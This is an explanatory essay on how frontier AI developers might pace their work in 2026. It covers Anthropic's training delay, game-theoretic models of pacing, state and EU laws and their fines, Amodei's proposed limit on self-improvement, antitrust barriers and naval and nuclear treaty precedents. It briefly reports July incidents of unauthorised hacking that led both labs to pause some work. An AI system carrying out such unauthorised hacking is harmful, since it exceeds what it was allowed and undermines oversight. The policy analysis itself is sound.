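*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November a few hours before OpenAI's essay, outlined principles for legislation and listed steps that Anthropic was taking voluntarily. The company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. The wait, which Amodei called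 an experiment, would not apply to work on alignment, security and safety.

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders never saw the original November start date and won't see training begin in January. Anthropic also decides when its preparations are good enough and which research counts as safety work, so it could end the delay or broaden the exemption without visibly breaking its promise.

One piece of evidence suggests that the delay is real. In the document it filed on 26 October for its stock market listing, Anthropic told investors that it had recently put off training a new model for more than a month. A false statement in such a document carries legal risk, so Anthropic has a reason not to lie about the delay, but the law doesn't oblige the company to continue it.

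Such evidence can matter if the developers are in a coordination game. In the standard example with a shared cost of 2.5 points whenever either developer races, B should pace only if it thinks the chance that A will pace is above two thirds. Suppose B starts at one half, and A would certainly announce a delay if it were pacing. If A would also make that announcement while racing, B learns nothing and races. If a racing A would falsely announce a delay only one time in five, the announcement raises B's estimate to 1/(1 + 0.2), or 83%, and B paces.

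### The race to the top

Without relying on such a calculation, Amodei argues that a company acting alone can show by example that careful practices are possible and then use "market-like forces" to spread them. When a new employee chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar influence. He calls this a race to the top, and stresses that he doesn't mean building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

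In the standard example, suppose that a developer that paces while its rival races attracts staff and customers worth x points, and the rival loses x points. Against a racing rival, pacing gets x points and racing gets 1. Against a pacing rival, pacing gets 3 and racing gets 5 − x. Pacing is therefore better in both cases if x is above 2, which is the same threshold as for an expected fine, but no regulator has to collect anything. However, new staff are useful only if there is more work to come, so x shrinks as a known last round approaches, and it is zero if nobody discovers the racing.

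The events of 2026 suggest that the mechanism worked better for openness than for speed. No outside party would have punished a company for abandoning any of these steps:

| Step | Could outsiders check it? | What rivals did next |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | The release, but not internal use | Kept developing, judging by Amodei's account of the lost lead |
| OpenAI pauses some training in August | No | Anthropic disclosed its own earlier pause two weeks later |
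| Anthropic promises access for embedded evaluators | Partly, through the evaluators | OpenAI promised the same |
| OpenAI pauses in September | No | Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days into the pause |
| OpenAI publishes its perplexity scores | No, because the test data is private | Anthropic published its own scores after 12 days |
| Anthropic delays a training run by six weeks | Only through its own statements | OpenAI proposed common limits but announced no delay |

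Publishing a score or admitting evaluators gives away information, but delaying a model can mean losing the lead, so a company would need a much larger reward from staff and customers to make up for a delay. Public comparison may encourage the smaller steps. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who thanked OpenAI for sharing its scores and added, "More than Anthropic did!" Anthropic's figures appeared soon afterwards.

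Amodei concedes that the race to the top works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Zvi thinks this is a bad trade-off because Anthropic's standards still seem to him far too low given the danger. He notes that Amodei thinks a company can also influence others from second place, though less strongly, which weakens the argument for staying ahead.

Other critics suspect that leaders call for restraint because they profit from it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing its stock market listing when Amodei proposed slowing the race down. A limit that binds everyone could protect the leader's position. Roussel and colleagues also found cases in which a leader prefers to pause regardless of what the laggard does, so a sincere fear of disaster and a commercial advantage can support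 the same proposal. Self-interest would give rivals a reason to refuse terms that keep them behind, though it would not make the proposal wrong.

It is hard to tell how much Anthropic has lost through restraint. Amodei says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead. Tech Trenches replies that Anthropic kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the listing. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning the six-week delay made headlines, but index funds also had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

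### Why the order of events does not show cause

When one company slows down after another, the first may have influenced the second, but both may also have reacted to the same event. The July incidents affected the whole industry. OpenAI and Anthropic each had their own unauthorised hacking to investigate, and each cited its own incidents as the reason for its summer pause. Each would probably have stopped some work that summer even if the other had not.

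It is just as hard to tell whether the September essays and speeches influenced one another. Altman had raised a joint pause with his staff before Amodei published, so his support for pacing can't simply be a response to the essay. His promise to admit embedded evaluators is better evidence of influence, because he made it in reply to Amodei and adopted the same specific measure. But OpenAI had already let METR and Redwood Research carry out a pilot review and might have expanded their access anyway.

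Anthropic's six-week delay was not a response to Pachocki's proposal, although the November headlines alone could give that impression. The filing of 26 October shows that Anthropic had already chosen to delay by then. OpenAI's shortage of computing power may also have caused restraint unrelated to rivals, since a company without enough chips may have to postpone some work anyway.

Release dates can also mislead in the other direction. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 during OpenAI's September pause, but it must have trained the model earlier and may not have known about the pause. Product launches reflect decisions made months before, so they are a poor measure of how a company responds to a recent announcement. Companies also have more reason to publicise delays than accelerations, so the public record overstates their restraint.

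Kaplan named fast-moving competitors as the reason Anthropic dropped its duty to pause. This is the clearest stated link between rivals' behaviour and a change of policy. Theory would predict that a developer would drop a burdensome pledge that others don't match. But a company may prefer to blame its competitors for a decision it wanted to make anyway, and Anthropic was also under pressure from the US Department of Defense that month.

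Comparing a company's training schedules from just before and just after a rival's announcement would provide better evidence. Companies keep these schedules private, but embedded evaluators with the access that Amodei promised could read them.

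## Laws and treaties that bind rivals

Governments can make a developer keep to a limit, while embedded evaluators can only reveal that it has abandoned one. The EU, California and New York have passed laws on the most capable AI models, and each law lets a public authority seek fines from developers. None of these laws limits how fast developers may advance their AI.

### What the three statutes require

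The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Providers must test these models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Constantin (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that by August 2025 Europe had put much of what Amodei was asking for into law.

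The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property.

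New York's RAISE Act now resembles California's law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, an amendment adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026.

| Law | Main duties | Who checks | Maximum fine | Enforceable from |
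|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began |
| SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | The state's emergency office receives reports, and only the Attorney General can sue | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
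| RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report incidents | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, and the Attorney General | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 1 January 2027 |

### Following a framework is not the same as obeying a limit

SB 53 lets the state enforce a company's published framework, but the company still writes the framework. Suppose A's framework says that it will not train a model above a certain size. If A trains one while that framework is in force, the Attorney General can sue. But A can change the framework first, and the law then requires it only to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

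A company can also keep its stricter promises out of the document the state enforces. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy, and worries that a company could prepare one submission for the law and another "for real".

SB 53 is more useful against secrecy. A developer that drops a limit from its framework must announce the change within a month, so its rivals learn of it sooner. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This gives rivals more reason to believe what a developer announces. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries are confidential,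 so rivals don't see them.

The EU's AI Act comes closer to setting a limit, because the Commission can decide that a provider hasn't reduced a risk enough and order it to restrict or withdraw the model. But Huijts argues in *Pacing Frontier AI Models* that internal research models and pre-market testing are generally outside the Act's scope. A developer could use a powerful model to build its successor for months before the Act's main duties applied to it.

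### The fines compared with the gain from a breach

A fine deters a breach only if the fine multiplied by the chance of proving the breach exceeds what the developer gains from it. Nobody knows what a breach would be worth to an AI developer, so the following figures are assumptions. Suppose a developer worth about $1 trillion, which is Anthropic's value according to Scientific American, could raise its value by 1%, or $10 billion, by secretly ignoring its safety framework for a few months.

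California's maximum fine for one violation, $1 million, is a ten-thousandth of that gain. Even if a court counted every day of a year-long breach as a separate violation, the total would be $365 million, less than 4% of the gain. Legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, but the original figure would have made little difference here.

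The EU's maximum fine rises with a company's turnover. If we also assume that the developer has an annual turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion. That would deter a breach worth up to $1.5 billion if the Commission was certain to prove it, or up to $750 million if the chance of proof was one half, but it would not deter a breach worth $10 billion.

The Commission's power to remove a model from the market could be a stronger deterrent. If a quarter of the developer's turnover came from the EU, losing that market for a year would cost it $12.5 billion in sales. The loss in profit would be smaller, because the company would save the cost of running the model there, but it could still be many times the fine. Customers, insurers and injured people who sue might add to the loss. But all these penalties lose their deterrent force if the developer expects the breach to give it a decisive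 lead.

Larger fines alone would not slow the race, because a developer that trains as fast as it can may still be complying fully with all three laws if it publishes an accurate framework and reports its incidents.

### Amodei's five principles

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei outlined a federal law that would restrict training and use as well as require disclosure. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describe its five principles:

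| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment when a company begins to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release, and public reports of serious incidents |
| Testing and audits | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block training, internal use or release |
| Embedded evaluators | Access like that of an employee for independent evaluators at every frontier company |
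| Limit on self-improvement | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build the next one |
| Pacing | Power to block models that pass a capability threshold without matching safety measures |

A qualified agency would set the thresholds and could extend the wait. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power but proposes no specific values. The law would apply only to frontier companies, and states could adopt stricter rules. Companies that complied would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

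The wait is the only principle with a number attached, so its effect is the easiest to estimate. Suppose the next model requires six months of research with existing AI, and a new model would double the speed of that research. Without a wait, the work takes three months. With a wait of three months, the developer completes half the work at the old speed and the rest in a month and a half, so it takes four and a half months in total. If the wait lasts W and the new model multiplies research speed by s, the delay is

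W × (1 − 1/s)

as long as the developer doesn't finish the work during the wait. A model that speeds up research tenfold would be delayed by nine tenths of the wait. The rule would therefore have little effect while AI contributes little to research, and its effect would grow as AI takes over more of the work. Amodei compares it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

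A common wait would also put a developer at little disadvantage to its American rivals, because they would have to wait too. But a regulator would have to find out how companies use their models internally, which is difficult without embedded evaluators. Safety work would be exempt, and much of this work may also help researchers make the next model more capable.

### Incumbents, regulators and foreign rivals

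Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objected that regulating companies with large legal teams would let them write the rules and keep others out. Amodei's exemption for smaller firms only partly answers this, since a successful challenger would lose the exemption just as it caught up. The wait might favour challengers, because it applies to models much more capable than earlier ones, and those usually come from the leaders. Licensing and audits are more likely to protect incumbents.

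Le Pogam also complained that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who would control it. Williamson had a similar worry, that the holder of a hostage might invent a breach. An agency that can extend one company's wait but not another's could choose the winner of the race. Amodei wants officials to follow clear procedures when they block a model, and courts could review their decisions, but a review that took months would itself delay the release. A weak regulator is also a danger. thezvi supports audits and risk reports but doubts they will have any force, because he can't see how to specify a report that an uncooperative company couldn't manipulate.

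The objection about foreign rivals is harder to answer, because an American law can't make a Chinese developer wait. Amodei wrote that US companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If US companies produced two new generations a year and each wait delayed them by 90 days, they would lose about six months a year. Chinese developers advancing at their current speed could then catch up in one to two years. But they might slow down too, since followers learn from leaders and would have less to learn from, as in Gan's model of a pause.

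Amodei would combine the law with tighter controls on exports of AI chips and on Chinese access to foreign data centres. Those measures could slow China without its consent, but they might also make China less willing to agree to a common limit. He still opposes a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. thezvi thinks the US lead is larger than Amodei suggests and asks him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone.

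### Why competitors can't simply sign a contract

Competition law may prohibit two developers from signing a contract to pace development, which a court could otherwise enforce without a new law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat an agreement to slow development as a restriction on output, like an agreement between oil companies to pump less oil.

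If a court found that the agreement was a "naked" restriction, whose only purpose was to limit competition, it would be illegal per se, and the companies could not defend it by showing that it made AI safer. If the restriction was part of a legitimate collaboration, the court would apply the rule of reason and weigh the benefits for competition against the harm. The law firm contrasts a joint slowdown with joint funding of safety research, under which each company sets its own schedule. Joint funding is much safer legally, but it leaves every developer free to race.

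In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a safety argument for restricting competition. An association of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, and argued that cheap work would endanger the public. The court refused to accept a defence that rested on the claim that competition itself was harmful.

European law raises a similar problem. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Huijts thinks AI companies may be able to discuss common safety standards if they don't make it harder for others to enter the market or grow. The treaty also allows some restrictive agreements whose benefits reach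 consumers, but the companies would have to prove that the restriction was indispensable.

Competition law can therefore punish developers for cooperating, as well as leave their pacing contract without a court to enforce it. EU competition fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, more than three times the AI Act's maximum for general-purpose models. In the United States, private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. Suppose A and B agree to pace in the standard example, and each expects to lose 2.5 points in fines and damages. Each would get 0.5 points, less than the 1 point it would get if both raced.

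### The waiver and what authorities did about it

Amodei recognised this problem in September, when he wrote that some forms of coordination would need government support. He suggested that the US government could mediate between the companies, or at least grant a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

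The request soon broadened. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about an antitrust exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* described resistance from lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies, who asked whether an exemption would strengthen the largest developers.

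Antitrust officials were also sceptical. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety, and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, agreed that genuine safety work needs no exemption.

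Private plaintiffs acted before the authorities did. On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, paying subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Their main evidence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), is that the other companies' leaders publicly endorsed the essay on the day it appeared. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) adds that the plaintiffs acknowledge AI's potential dangers. Public support for an idea is weak evidence of an agreement, but the case gives company lawyers a reason to discourage even conditional offers to slow down.

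European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen backed the call to slow down and said she would invite the leading developers to talks (Reuters, *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks*, 2026). The next day, the EU's top antitrust enforcer raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies, while a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible collaborations before judging them (Perlman, *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, 2026).

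### Legal ways to cooperate

Lawyers have proposed several routes to joint safety work that require no antitrust exemption. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a planned collaboration. The Federal Trade Commission can issue advisory opinions, and a US law on joint research offers partial protection. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests.

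The two agencies could also publish general guidance. aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel* explains that US companies had lacked general guidelines on collaboration between competitors since December 2024, when the agencies withdrew the old ones. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July. In September the Justice Department was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety. Woodward mentioned a possible model, a 2014 policy statement reassuring companies that wanted to exchange technical information about cyberattacks.

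That model fits some kinds of cooperation much better than others. Mondaq notes that developers could probably share information about weaknesses in models or methods of defence, but that an agreement on release dates, capabilities or the speed of development is much closer to what antitrust law forbids. Guidance also describes only what an agency intends to do. Courts may find it persuasive, but it doesn't stop customers or state governments from suing.

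In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts whether developers needed special protection to slow down together. Almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption, and the most common view was that guidance would be enough. One expert warned that industries have often used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. Another preferred direct regulation of AI, arguing that developers had shown they would not protect the public voluntarily.

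Direct regulation would avoid most of the antitrust problem, since companies that separately obey the same law have made no agreement with each other. It would also provide the enforcement that a private agreement lacks. Legislation is therefore the clearest way to impose a common limit on the pace of AI development within one country.

### The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930

Countries that want to bind each other usually need a treaty, and many treaties have an end date. The naval treaties between the world wars are a useful test of how countries behave as that date approaches, because historians know what each country built and when.

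In February 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to end an expensive race in capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. They agreed to scrap or cancel dozens of them and, with a few exceptions, to start no new ones for ten years. The treaty also fixed the total size of each fleet, in the ratio 5 : 5 : 3 : 1.67 : 1.67. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the halt to the end of 1936 and added limits on smaller warships:

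| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) | Heavy cruisers, from 1930 (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 180,000 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 135,000 | 146,800 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 108,400 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | Did not accept a limit |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | Did not accept a limit |

Japan accepted the smaller ratio partly because the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

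The treaties were legally binding, but no inspectors or court enforced them, so a country's only protection against a breach was to build more ships itself. The London treaty explicitly allowed this through what was in effect a release clause. A country that felt threatened by construction outside the treaty could exceed its limits after notifying the others, which could then expand in proportion. It helped that battleships took years to build in large shipyards, where foreign observers would almost certainly notice them, although they couldn't easily determine their weight.

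The London limits were set to expire on 31 December 1936, but the Washington treaty would have continued after that date unless a member gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, so both treaties lapsed at the end of 1936, and everybody knew the date two years in advance.

### What the navies built before and after the end

The halt on battleships held well between the three largest navies. Neither Japan nor the United States began building one between 1922 and the autumn of 1937. Competition moved to ships that the treaties limited less strictly. All five countries built large cruisers after 1922, because the Washington treaty limited their size but not their number. This is why the 1930 conference tried to limit them too.

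Japan also prepared for the limits to end while they still applied. It understated the weight of its Mogami-class cruisers and designed them so that it could later replace their 6-inch guns with 8-inch ones, as it did from 1939. In 1934 and 1935 it began two support ships that it could quickly convert into aircraft carriers. In October 1934, two months before Japan gave notice, its naval staff asked for designs for a battleship with 18-inch guns. Japan began building that battleship, the Yamato, in November 1937. It weighed about 64,000 tons, nearly twice the old limit.

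Other countries were ready too. Britain ordered two new battleships in July 1936 and laid their keels on 1 January 1937, the first day after the treaties lapsed. It began three more by the end of July, and the United States began one in October. France had already exceeded the tonnage it was allowed to replace before 1937 by beginning the Richelieu in October 1935.

After Japan walked out of the negotiations, Britain, the United States and France tried to save part of the naval treaty system with another treaty in March 1936. It limited the size of individual ships but not of whole fleets, and it let members respond if outsiders built larger ships. Because Japan would not accept the limits or reveal its plans, the members raised the maximum gun size from 14 inches back to 16 in 1937 and the maximum battleship size to 45,000 tons in 1938.

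### Did the end date cause the breakdown?

Restraint weakened as the end approached, but mostly in countries' plans and preparations. Under backward induction, each navy should have started building battleships before the last day, and its rivals should have foreseen this and started even earlier, but Japan, Britain and the United States did not start before the last day.

One likely reason is that breaking a time limit just before it expires gains very little. A country that began a battleship in October 1936 instead of January 1937 would have gained three months on a ship that took about four years to build, and would have given its rivals an excuse to start at once. In the standard example, by contrast, the temptation is the same 2 points in every round, including the last. A limit on AI training that expires in December resembles the battleship case if starting a month early only means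 finishing a month early, but it resembles the standard example, or something worse, if that month could decide the race.

An agreement with an expiry date can still lead to a rush afterwards. The navies could lawfully design ships and order materials before the limits expired, and developers under a limit on training could similarly buy chips and prepare data. An agreement that limited only training could therefore end with all the developers ready to start very large runs on the same day. Gan's model of a pause shows how such preparations can also leave less time to respond if a developer cheats.

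The naval system broke down mainly for reasons other than its end date. Many Japanese officers had resented the 1922 ratio from the start and wanted at least 70% of the American total. After Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi accepted the London treaty over the naval staff's objections, a nationalist shot him in November 1930, and he died the following year. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931 and announced in 1933 that it would leave the League of Nations. The United States had let its fleet fall well below the treaty limits, but in March 1934 Congress authorised building up to them, which would have made Japan's lower ratio matter more. In Europe, France was responding to new German and Italian ships.

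Japan's wish to leave also created the last round. The Washington treaty would have continued past 1936 if Japan had still wanted it. A treaty without a fixed end can avoid a last round only while every member prefers to stay. The two-year notice period gave the other members time to prepare, but it also meant they knew when the race would resume.

### New START

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, took effect in February 2011. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and up to 18 inspections a year. The treaty could be extended only once, by up to five years. The two governments used that extension in 2021, so both then knew that the treaty would expire on 5 February 2026.

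Inspections under New START stopped long before its limits expired. The United States and Russia suspended visits in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in August 2022. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation but said it would still respect the numerical limits. The US State Department reported in early 2025 that Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, but the department could no longer send inspectors to check. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the treaty expired without a successor.

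Russia suspended New START three years before the treaty was due to end and linked the suspension to Western support for Ukraine, so the war explains the suspension better than the expiry date does. Neither Russia nor the United States rushed to build a much larger arsenal in those years, perhaps because each already had enough weapons to destroy the other and had little to gain from a short head start. An AI developer that expected a decisive advantage from its next model would not have that reason to wait.
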